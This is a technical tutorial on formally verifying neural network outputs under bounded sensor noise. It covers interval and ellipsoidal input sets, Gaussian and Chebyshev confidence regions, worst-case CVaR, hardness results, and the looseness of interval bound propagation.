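# Certifying neural network predictions against bounded sensor noise with interval and ellipsoidal reachable sets

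## What is certified when a network reads noisy sensors

Neural network verification is the study of proving statements about every output a trained network can give for a set of inputs. Such a set usually holds infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it. Sensor noise is one source of these sets. A sensor's reading differs slightly from the quantity it measures, and the network passes part of that error on to its prediction. If engineers can bound the error, they can compute a region that provably contains every prediction the noise could cause. The bound is often a box, which gives each sensor its own tolerance, or an ellipsoid, which limits the errors of all the sensors jointly.

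Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths (2021) work through a typical case in *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators*. The operators of a refinery or a power grid often have no usable physical model of the plant, but they have long recordings from its sensors. They can use these to train a network that takes the current measurement and the N measurements before it and predicts the next one. With p sensors, the network's input is a list of p(N + 1) numbers. If the next measurement is far from the prediction, something may have broken. But sensor noise makes every number in the input slightly wrong, and different noise would have led to a different prediction. To tell a fault from ordinary noise, the operators need to know how much the noise can change the prediction.

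Only the noisy sensor reading is available, not the true value. If the reading lies within 0.1 of the true value, the true value also lies within 0.1 of the reading, so Hashemi and colleagues centre the set of possible inputs on the reading.

### The network, its inputs and its outputs

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The hidden layers then apply ReLU, the function max(0, s), to every coordinate. With L hidden layers, the network f computes

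z⁰ = x

zᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏzᵏ + bᵏ), for k = 0, …, L − 1

f(x) = Wᴸzᴸ + bᴸ

where the raised letters number the layers and are not powers. The value that enters a ReLU, a coordinate of Wᵏzᵏ + bᵏ, is the neuron's pre-activation.

Let the input set X be all the inputs that the noise allows. The reachable set f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X} is the set of all outputs the network f gives for inputs in X. The user chooses a set S of permitted outputs. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) calls the network safe if f(X) ⊆ S.

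The exact reachable set f(X) is rarely available. ReLU can fold a convex set into a non-convex one, as *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) illustrates, and each further layer can fold it again. Verification methods therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set R that provably contains f(X). If R lies inside the permitted region S, then so does f(X). Together, these two inclusions form a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed noise can push the output outside S.

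For regression, where the network predicts a quantity, S is usually a range of acceptable values. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) certifies networks that estimate the charge left in a lithium-ion battery and the remaining life of a turbine engine. At each time step, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the output under bounded sensor noise. A time step passes if both bounds fall inside the allowed range, and the network's robustness score is the share of time steps that pass.

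A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If it picks class i, the margin over a competing class j is fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x), and the classification is robust if every margin stays positive for every x in X. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) state the condition in this form in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. Subtracting row j from row i in the last weight matrix, and doing the same for the biases, gives a network whose single output is the margin. Certifying a choice among ten classes then means proving that all nine margins stay above zero, so a method that bounds one real number works for both regression and classification.

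### Boxes and ellipsoids

A box with centre c and radius vector r is the set of all x with |x − c| ≤ r, coordinate by coordinate. An ellipsoid is

E(c, P) = all x with (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1

where c is again the centre and the shape matrix P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of P point along the ellipsoid's axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are half the lengths of those axes. If P is diagonal with entries a² and b², the formula reduces to the familiar ellipse (x₁ − c₁)²/a² + (x₂ − c₂)²/b² ≤ 1. Entries off the diagonal tilt it.

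A reading from two sensors can be plotted as a point, with one sensor's value on each axis. The box is an upright rectangle around that point, and at its corners both sensors are off by their maximum at once. The largest upright ellipse that fits inside the box touches each side once and excludes the corners. A tilted ellipse can describe sensors with correlated errors, which an upright rectangle cannot. Which shape to use depends on where the bound comes from, such as a manufacturer's tolerance or a probability model cut off at a chosen confidence level.

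### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two sensor inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

The sensors read (0.5, 0). At this reading, both pre-activations equal 0.5 and the network predicts y = 0. The noise can move the input anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around the reading. This disc is the input set E(c, P), with c = (0.5, 0) and P diagonal with both entries 0.25.

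Both neurons are unstable, meaning each has a positive pre-activation at some points in the disc and a negative one at others. For example, h₁ = −0.2 at (0.15, −0.35). The network's formula therefore differs between parts of the disc.

| Neurons with positive pre-activation | Part of the disc | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₂ between −x₁ and x₁ | y = 2x₂ |
| first only | x₂ above x₁ | y = x₁ + x₂ |
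| second only | x₂ below −x₁ | y = x₂ − x₁ |

(On the boundary between two parts, where a pre-activation is zero, the neighbouring formulas agree.)

Every point of the disc has x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Where both neurons are on, y = 2x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Where only the first is on, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so y = x₁ + x₂ is less than 2x₂ and lies between 0 and 1. Where only the second is on, y lies between −1 and 0 by symmetry. The point (0.5, 0.5) gives y = 1 and (0.5, −0.5) gives y = −1. Along the line between them, y = 2x₂ takes every value in between, so the exact output range is [−1, 1].

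A shorter proof uses the fact that ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so |ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)| ≤ |h₁ − h₂| = 2|x₂| ≤ 1. Fazlyab and colleagues use an inequality of this kind, which relates two neurons, in their method. The only property of the disc that the short proof uses is |x₂| ≤ 0.5, so it also holds on the smallest box around the disc, where x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The true range is [−1, 1] for both shapes, so any extra width in a computed range comes from the method used to compute it.

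### Safe but useless enclosures

Suppose the user of this network permits outputs from −1.2 to 1.2, and every possible output lies in that range. An enclosure of [−1.1, 1.1] would prove that the property holds. An enclosure of [−1.5, 1.5] would also be valid, because it contains every possible output, but it would not prove the property, because it extends beyond the permitted range. The excess of the enclosure over the reachable set is the method's conservatism. It can prevent the method from certifying a property that holds, but it can never produce a false certificate.

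Much of the error in these bounds arises when a method doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. Troxell and colleagues construct networks that exploit this weakness. In one of them, two neurons receive the same signal s with different biases b > c, and the output adds up differences of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), which are never negative. A method that bounds the two neurons separately may get a negative lower bound by combining the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, even though no input produces both. The error grows with the number of such pairs in the network.

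The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes soundness from completeness in verification methods. A sound method reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete method also always reaches a verdict, and it reports a violation only if there is one. Methods that use a single enclosure are sound but incomplete. If the enclosure extends outside S, they should return "unknown", because the reachable set may still lie inside S.

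Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A method that always returned the set of all real numbers would be sound, because that set encloses any output, but it would certify nothing. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous. Still, the field penalises a wrong answer far more heavily than a missing one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result.

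For larger networks, the exact output range is unknown, so an enclosure cannot be compared with it. Kopetzki and Günnemann compute both an outer approximation of the reachable set and an inner one, which contains only outputs that certainly occur. The true set lies between the two, so the outer approximation can overestimate it by no more than the gap between them.

Proofs of soundness usually assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round their results. Murray tested this assumption on a formally verified certifier. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, he found no test image whose certificate rounding would invalidate at the standard noise sizes. He then altered a digit classifier by adding a huge constant to its last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. The certifier still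 approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, likewise fooled every verifier they tested with networks built to exploit the order and precision of the arithmetic. The danger looks small for an honestly trained sensor model, but not for one from an untrusted supplier.

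### Why exact answers are expensive

The table for the example network amounts to a complete method. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the network is an affine function, and its extremes over a box or an ellipsoid are easy to find. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns to check. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to these patterns. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a network reaches a given set of outputs. Without the limit, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one layer and a single output, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

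Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking an upper bound on a ReLU network's output is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for any input set that contains a small ball, however simple the set. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. Each node i gets an input xᵢ, and each edge gets two ReLU neurons that add its weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output. If the nodes are split into two groups, with xᵢ set to 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The network can give a positive output if and only if some split has positive total weight, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Scaling all the inputs down does not change the sign of the output, and suitable biases move the construction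 to any point, so it fits inside any box or ellipsoid of positive volume.

Sensor networks have an advantage over image classifiers because they have few inputs. The number of regions on which a network is affine grows at most like n^(Ld), for d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. Even so, two sensors with five readings each and two hidden layers of 50 neurons give a bound of 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴ regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm does essentially better in general than going through the regions. It also shows that approximating the maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum for every network.

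These results concern the worst case, but the hard networks do not all depend on exact weight values. Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after small Gaussian noise is added to each weight and bias. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In practice, the conservatism of a fast method should be measured for each network.

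### Robustness and accuracy

A certificate bounds how far noise can move a prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. A network that always outputs 7 has a reachable set of one point because noise cannot change its output. In the example above, the range [−1, 1] correctly bounds the network's output even if the quantity it should predict is 3.

Hashemi and colleagues bound only the change in the prediction caused by noise in the readings. They assume the network is well trained and neglect the distance between its prediction from noise-free readings and the true next value, though they note that a detector could include a second ellipsoid for that error. The assumption matters in fault detection, because a badly trained network with a tight certificate would raise alarms on a healthy plant.

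A common measure for classifiers is verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies for the stated noise size. Verified accuracy can be low because the network misclassifies inputs, because noise of that size can change its predictions, or because the enclosure of its possible outputs is too loose to prove that noise cannot change them.

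## From sensor noise to a bounded set of inputs

A certificate covers only the inputs in its input set, so it depends on a correct bound on the noise. Some sensor errors have a hard limit, which an engineer can take from the sensor's specification. Others are random and can in principle be arbitrarily large, so the engineer has to choose a bound and accept a small probability that the true error falls outside it.

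### Limits from the specification

A digital sensor that rounds to the nearest multiple of a step Δ adds an error of at most Δ/2. For example, a 12-bit converter that divides a range of 10 bar into 4,096 steps adds at most about 0.0012 bar. If sensor i also has a guaranteed tolerance tᵢ, its total error is at most rᵢ = tᵢ + Δᵢ/2, and these limits form a box with radius vector r. The box is valid however the errors are related, even if every sensor errs in the same direction at every time step.

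Many figures in a datasheet are not guaranteed tolerances. Keysight, a maker of test instruments, uses "specification" for warranted performance and "typical" for performance that at least 80% of its products meet. In the support thread *hdc2080 temp accuracy standard deviation across devices*, Texas Instruments staff say the company warrants the HDC2080 sensor's maximum temperature error for every part sold, but gives no maximum outside 5 to 60 °C. In Microchip's *Characteristics Graphs*, however, "maximum" means the mean plus three standard deviations, a value the company neither tests nor ensures. If the errors are Gaussian, about one part in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the mean.

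If a datasheet gives only the spread of the errors, designers have to set their own limits. In the amplifier datasheet *OPA2992-Q1, OPA4992-Q1, OPA992-Q1* (2022), Texas Instruments suggests basing them on the standard deviation, since about 68% of units lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

### Cutting off Gaussian noise

Let v be the vector of errors of n sensors, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each error, and the other entries measure how the errors vary together. If v is Gaussian, no bounded set contains every possible value of v. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a confidence ellipsoid, which contains v with probability at least p, for a chosen p.

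To find its size, change coordinates to w = Σ^(−1/2)v. The entries of w are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and

vᵀΣ⁻¹v = w₁² + … + wₙ²

The right-hand side follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. Let χ²ₙ(p) be its p-quantile, the value it stays below with probability p. Then v lies in the ellipsoid E(0, χ²ₙ(p)Σ) with probability p. For two sensors, the probability that the sum stays below t is 1 − e^(−t/2). Setting this to 0.95 gives t = −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99, so the 95% ellipse has the shape matrix 5.99Σ. Hashemi and colleagues scale one sensor's variance this way, from 0.0214 to 0.128, in their simulation of a slider on a rotating beam. The resulting bound allows errors of up to 0.36 in that sensor's readings.

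A box can also serve as a confidence set for Gaussian noise. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2011) compares the two shapes. For a 95% box covering two sensors, it gives each sensor a 97.5% interval, so the chance that either interval fails is at most 5%. The box then extends 2.24 standard deviations from the centre along each sensor's axis, while the 95% ellipse extends 2.45. With independent errors of variance 2 and 1, the areas are similar: 26.6 for the ellipse and 28.4 for the box. If both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1.9, as can happen when one instrument takes both measurements, the ellipse's area falls to 11.8 and the box's rises to 40.1.

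The shapes differ more as the number of sensors grows. By JCGM's tables, a 95% ellipsoid for 50 errors extends 8.22 standard deviations along each axis and a 95% box only 3.29, but the corners of the box lie far outside the ellipsoid. Suppose the errors are independent with variance 1. If the network's output followed one sensor, it could move by 8.22 within the ellipsoid and 3.29 within the box. If the output were the sum of all 50 readings, it could move by about 58 within the ellipsoid and 165 within the box, because the box allows every sensor to reach its limit at once. The better shape therefore depends on how the network combines its inputs.

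### When only the mean and covariance are known

Engineers can often estimate the covariance of the noise without knowing its distribution. Chebyshev's inequality still gives a confidence ellipsoid. Chen's *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors* (2007) contains the version needed here, and Navarro (2013), in *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*, gives a short derivation. In the coordinates w, each entry has mean zero and variance 1, so Z = vᵀΣ⁻¹v has mean n for any distribution. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean n exceeds t with probability at most n/t. Setting n/t equal to 1 − p gives the ellipsoid

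E(0, n/(1 − p) · Σ)

For two sensors at 95%, the factor is 2/0.05 = 40 instead of 5.99, which makes the radius about 2.6 times larger. In the earlier example network with two sensors, if the disc of radius 0.5 around the reading is the 95% ellipse for Gaussian noise, the Chebyshev disc has a radius of 1.29. The exact output range then grows from [−1, 1] to about [−2.26, 2.26], before any added conservatism from the verification method.

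No factor smaller than 40 works for every distribution. For example, suppose the factor is 30 and the noise has Z = 32 in one case out of 16 and is zero otherwise. Z then has the required mean of 2, but the noise falls outside the ellipsoid 6.25% of the time. Real sensor noise rarely looks like this. Gaussian noise leaves the ellipsoid with factor 40 only about twice in a billion readings.

The factor must be larger if the mean and covariance are estimated. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, derive a bound for the next sample after N independent ones. For two sensors at 95%, their formula gives a factor of about 51 with 100 samples and 41 with 1,000. With fewer than 39 samples, it gives no ellipsoid. The 95% probability is taken over both the calibration samples and the new reading, so an unlucky set of calibration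 samples can still produce an ellipsoid that is too small.

### The probability attached to a certificate

Let E be a set that contains the random input X with probability at least p, and let R be an enclosure of f(E). Whenever X lies in E, the output f(X) lies in f(E) and therefore in R. Hence

P(f(X) ∈ R) ≥ P(X ∈ E) ≥ p

Fazlyab and colleagues prove this for confidence regions of any shape. They also pose the reverse problem of finding the largest p for which the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the permitted region S.

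The true probability is usually higher than p, because inputs outside E can also give outputs in R. In the example network, |y| is at most 2|x₂|, and |x₂| stays below 0.5 (2.45 standard deviations) with probability 98.5%. The output therefore stays in [−1, 1] at least 98.5% of the time, although the disc alone guarantees only 95%.

An ellipsoid around a noisy reading contains the true value exactly when the noise lies in the same ellipsoid centred on zero, so in the long run a share p of these ellipsoids contain the true value. This share can mislead about a single reading. If a tank's level sensor reports −0.3 m, the operators know that the error is large, because the level cannot be negative. The share p also does not apply separately to the readings that pass certification. At most a share 1 − p of all readings pass even though their true values would give a forbidden output, but if few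 readings pass, these cases could make up much more than 1 − p of those that do.

A single ellipsoid gives no upper bound on the probability of a safe output, and one small unsafe patch inside it makes the certificate fail. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses many boxes instead. The algorithm starts with a region that holds nearly all of the Gaussian distribution, splits it into boxes, and runs a fast verifier on each to label it safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The algorithm keeps splitting the most probable undecided box until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. This gives a much more precise answer but requires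 many verification runs.

### One ellipsoid per reading or one for all

An estimator that uses several past readings receives a separate error vector with each. Hashemi and colleagues give each reading its own ellipsoid. If the errors of q readings are independent and each lies in its ellipsoid with probability p, then all of them do with probability p^q. For p = 0.95, this is 0.9025 for two readings and about 0.60 for ten. The alternative is a single ellipsoid for the vector that stacks the errors of all the readings.

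Hashemi and colleagues argue in an appendix that separate ellipsoids never give a looser bound on the prediction than one stacked ellipsoid. Let d₁ and d₂ be the values of vᵀΣ⁻¹v for two readings of two sensors. The separate ellipsoids require d₁ ≤ 5.99 and d₂ ≤ 5.99. Adding these conditions gives d₁ + d₂ ≤ 11.98, which is the stacked ellipsoid in their comparison. The claim holds for this stacked ellipsoid because it contains every pair of errors that the separate ellipsoids allow, and more. The bound computed by their semidefinite program is also no looser with separate ellipsoids, because the program has one adjustable weight for each ellipsoid and making the weights equal gives the stacked version.

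However, the stacked ellipsoid in this comparison has a probability of 98.25%, against 90.25% for the separate ones. At equal probability the claim fails, because neither set contains the other. The sum d₁ + d₂ follows the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 0.9025 quantile is about 7.84, so the stacked ellipsoid becomes d₁ + d₂ ≤ 7.84. It excludes the case d₁ = d₂ = 5.99, which the separate ellipsoids include, but includes d₁ = 7.5 with d₂ = 0, which they exclude.

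The table shows how far a simple linear output can move under each set, in units of one error's standard deviation. The output is either a single reading of one sensor or the sum of two readings from that sensor.

| Set for two readings | Probability | Output follows one reading | Output adds both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, each ≤ 5.99 | 90.25% | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| Stacked, sum ≤ 11.98 | 98.25% | 3.46 | 4.90 |
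| Stacked, sum ≤ 7.84 | 90.25% | 2.80 | 3.96 |

The gap widens with the number of readings. For ten readings of two sensors and a total probability of 95%, an output that follows one reading can move by 3.25 with separate ellipsoids and by 5.60 with a joint ellipsoid. An output that sums ten readings can move by 32.5 with separate ellipsoids and by 17.7 with a joint one. Separate ellipsoids therefore give tighter bounds for a network that reacts mainly to the latest measurement, and a joint ellipsoid gives tighter bounds for one that averages over a long window. Hashemi and colleagues also have a practical reason to use separate ellipsoids, which keep the same shape matrix at every time step.

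### Correlated noise, bias and drift

The rule p^q assumes that the errors of different readings are independent, but a slow disturbance, such as a temperature change, can make them correlated. Even then, p^q is still a lower bound if the noise is jointly Gaussian with mean zero. This follows from the Gaussian correlation inequality, which Latała and Matlak's *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (2015) proves in full. If two convex sets are symmetric about zero, the probability that the noise lies in both is at least the product of the separate probabilities. Applying this to one reading after another gives p^q.

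A joint ellipsoid loses this protection if engineers compute it as though the readings were independent. For example, if the errors of two readings are always identical, then d₁ + d₂ = 2d₁, and the ellipsoid with limit 7.84 contains them with a probability of 86%, not 90.25%. Engineers who know the correlation can include it in the covariance of the stacked vector, which restores the stated probability and can make the ellipsoid much thinner.

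If the noise is not Gaussian, the failure probabilities of separate ellipsoids can add up in the worst case. The probability that all q readings lie inside their ellipsoids is then only guaranteed to be at least 1 − q(1 − p). With p = 95%, that is 90% for two readings and 50% for ten. A stacked Chebyshev ellipsoid avoids this problem because the sum of the q values of vᵀΣ⁻¹v has mean nq whatever the correlation between readings, so the factor nq/(1 − p) is always valid.

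Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, allow for partial knowledge of both the input distributions and the dependence between inputs. They divide each input's range into intervals, give each interval a lower and an upper probability, and bound the dependence between inputs. Propagating these bounds through the network gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output, which hold for every joint input distribution consistent with the input bounds. They have not yet implemented the method, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer.

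Bias is more dangerous than correlation. A miscalibrated sensor adds the same error b to every reading, so the noise no longer has mean zero. Hashemi and colleagues shift both sensors on the beam by 0.3 in one fault scenario. With their covariance matrix, bᵀΣ⁻¹b is about 5.5, so the bias alone almost reaches the edge of the 95% ellipse, where this value is 5.99. That ellipse, centered on the biased reading, would contain the true value only about 46% of the time. Taking more readings does not help, because each has the same error.

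If engineers can show that the bias b satisfies √(bᵀΣ⁻¹b) ≤ β, adding β to the ellipsoid's radius restores the guarantee. For two sensors at 95%, the squared radius becomes (2.45 + β)², or 11.9 for β = 1. Drift is a bias that changes over time, so β must cover the largest drift that can build up before the next calibration. In the box model, engineers add each sensor's largest possible bias to that sensor's radius.

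### Worst-case conditional value-at-risk

A confidence ellipsoid limits how often the noise exceeds a bound, but it places no limit on the size of the excess. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, replaces the hard cut-off with a measure that takes the size into account. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a loss L at level ε is the average loss in the worst share ε of cases. With ε = 0.05, it is the average over the worst 5%. In formula form,

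CVaR_ε(L) = min over β of { β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/ε }

where β is now a threshold for the loss. The worst-case CVaR is the highest value that the CVaR can take over all distributions with the given mean and covariance.

For an ellipsoid, the loss is Z − k, where Z = vᵀΣ⁻¹v and k is the factor that scales Σ. Kishida requires the worst-case CVaR of this loss to be at most zero, so Z must average at most k over the worst fraction ε of cases. Z is never negative and has mean n. The worst cases contribute ε times their average to this mean, so their average cannot exceed n/ε. It equals n/ε when the noise is zero in all other cases, so the smallest suitable factor is k = n/ε.

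With ε = 1 − p, this equals the Chebyshev factor n/(1 − p), which is 40 for two sensors at 95%. The two ellipsoids coincide when only the mean and covariance of the noise are known and the ellipsoid is centred on the mean with the shape of Σ, leaving only its scale free. If the full distribution were known, they would generally differ. For Gaussian noise and two sensors, the 95% confidence ellipse has a factor of 5.99, while the CVaR condition would require 7.99. The general reason for the match is that a worst-case CVaR condition is equivalent to a limit on the worst-case probability of violation for any single quadratic constraint, as Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) prove in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information*.

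Kishida's method therefore does not make the ellipsoid smaller, but it also works with other input sets, such as polytopes, and its guarantee limits the average violation in the worst cases as well as the frequency of violations. In a test with a small neural controller, it produced the same ellipses as the method of Fazlyab and colleagues.

Kishida also tested a classifier of handwritten digits on random inputs from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. With Gaussian inputs, the classifier was always right, and its margin over the strongest competing class averaged 4.28 in the worst fifth of cases. With inputs from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often, it was right 94.3% of the time, and its average margin in the worst fifth fell to −0.09. Because these distributions share the same mean and covariance, a bound computed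 only from those two quantities must cover the worse case even when the noise is Gaussian.

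## Propagating intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to enclose a network's outputs. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, so the enclosure after each layer is a box. The method is fast and sound, but it can greatly overestimate the range of outputs unless the network was trained using these bounds.

### The algorithm

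Describe the box that enters a layer by its centre m and its vector of half-widths r. After an affine layer Wz + b, the new box has

centre Wm + b and half-width |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, write z = m + d, where |dⱼ| ≤ rⱼ for every j. The i-th output then differs from its value at the centre by the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼdⱼ. This sum is largest when each dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, which makes it equal to the i-th entry of |W|r.

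ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid. The next layer then takes the centre (l′ + u′)/2 and half-width (u′ − l′)/2 of each new interval [l′, u′] as input.

Soundness follows by induction. If a box contains every vector that can enter a layer, the box computed from it contains every vector that can leave that layer. The first box contains all the allowed inputs, so the last one contains all the outputs they can produce.

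Each affine layer takes two matrix products, one with W and one with |W|, so propagating the intervals requires about as much computation as running the network twice. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports training times for a small digit classifier. One pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 1.5 seconds without any bounds, and two minutes with a tighter bounding method.

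For classifiers, Gowal and colleagues get tighter results with negligible extra computation by bounding the margin between class scores directly instead of bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden value z lies in [0, 1] and two classes have scores 2z + 0.5 and 2z. Bounding the scores separately gives [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2], which only guarantees that the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Subtracting the scores first cancels z and gives the true margin, 0.5.

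### Two interval bounds on the example

The example network has pre-activations h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output y = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). Its inputs lie in a disc of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0), and its exact output range is [−1, 1].

IBP starts from a box, so the simplest approach is to enclose the disc in the square with centre (0.5, 0) and half-width 0.5. The intervals for both pre-activations then have centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives [−0.5, 1.5]. ReLU turns these intervals into [0, 1.5], and the difference of two numbers from [0, 1.5] lies in [−1.5, 1.5].

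The first layer's bounds can be computed directly from the ellipsoid, without the square. Over an ellipsoid E(c, P), a linear function wᵀx + b takes exactly the values within √(wᵀPw) of wᵀc + b. Here P is diagonal with both entries 0.25 and the entries of w are ±1, so the square root is about 0.707. Both pre-activations therefore lie in [−0.207, 1.207], and y lies in [−1.207, 1.207]. The bounds on y from the square and the ellipsoid both exceed the permitted range of ±1.2, though the ellipsoid's bound does so by less than 0.01.

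The exact first step helps more when sensor errors are correlated. For example, if two errors each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1.9, a neuron that computes the difference between the two readings can move by at most √(5.99 × 0.2), or about 1.09, within the 95% ellipse. The smallest box around that ellipse lets each reading move by up to 3.46 and the difference by up to 6.92.

### The wrapping effect

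Starting from the disc removes the slack between 1.5 and 1.207. The remaining slack, between 1.207 and 1, arises because IBP bounds each neuron separately. For y to reach 1.207, h₁ would have to equal 1.207 while h₂ was zero or negative. The only point of the disc where h₁ equals 1.207 is about (0.85, 0.35), and h₂ is 0.5 there, so y is 0.707.

Rauh and Auer's *Interval Extension of Neural Network Models for the Electrochemical Behavior* bounds the outputs of networks that model fuel cells and describes two sources of overestimation in interval methods. One is the wrapping effect, which comes from enclosing a rotated or non-convex set in an upright box. In the example, the first layer turns the input square into a diamond with area 2 in the plane of h₁ and h₂. The upright box around the diamond has area 4, so half of the box consists of pairs that no input produces.

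The dependency problem arises when a variable occurs more than once in a formula. For example, if tanh(s) is written as (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/(eˢ + e⁻ˢ) and s is in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic that treats each occurrence of s independently gives about [−3.19, 3.19]. Rauh and Auer use the equivalent formula 2/(1 + e^(−2s)) − 1, in which s occurs once, which gives the true range of about [−0.76, 0.76]. In a ReLU network, each step of IBP already gives the smallest box around the image of the previous box, so all the slack comes from replacing that image with a box between steps.

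Wrapping does not depend on ReLU. Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute y = h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, whose range over the square is [−1, 1]. IBP would give [−2, 2], because it adds up the effects of x₁ through the two neurons when they actually cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express this loss as a difference between two formulas. For a purely linear network and an input box with half-width ε in every direction, the smallest output box has half-widths

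|Wᴸ ⋯ W¹W⁰| ε

while IBP gives

|Wᴸ| ⋯ |W¹||W⁰| ε

with ε standing for a vector that has this value in every entry. In the first formula, terms with opposite signs cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the second, they cannot.

The error compounds with depth. For example, if each layer of a network rotates the plane by 45 degrees, eight layers make a full turn and return a square input set to where it started. But each layer multiplies the half-width of the IBP box by √2, so after eight layers the box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

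*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for layers of n neurons whose weight matrices are random rotations or reflections. Each layer widens the IBP box by a factor of about √(2n/π). The smallest box around the true output set widens by this factor only at the first layer, because several rotations or reflections in a row amount to a single rotation or reflection. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8. After five layers, the IBP box is about 32,000 times as wide as the input box, when a box about 8 times as wide would suffice.

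Even in shallow networks, IBP boxes become looser as layers get wider. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the half-width of the smallest output box divided by the half-width of the IBP box, so that 1 means no slack. For a linear network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, they derive a ratio that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of hidden neurons. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is 0.056, which makes the IBP box about 18 times too wide. For a small sensor model with 20 hidden neurons, the same formula gives 0.28. ReLU raises the ratio by a factor of about √2 in wide layers.

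### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Krukowski and colleagues try two older techniques from rigorous numerical computing. Both track how the neurons depend on each other, which an ellipsoid can also do. The first, affine arithmetic, represents every value in the network as a linear function of shared variables that each range over [−1, 1]. Suppose A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, with x, y and z in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately, so it bounds A + B by [−5, 9]. In affine arithmetic, the x and y terms cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3].

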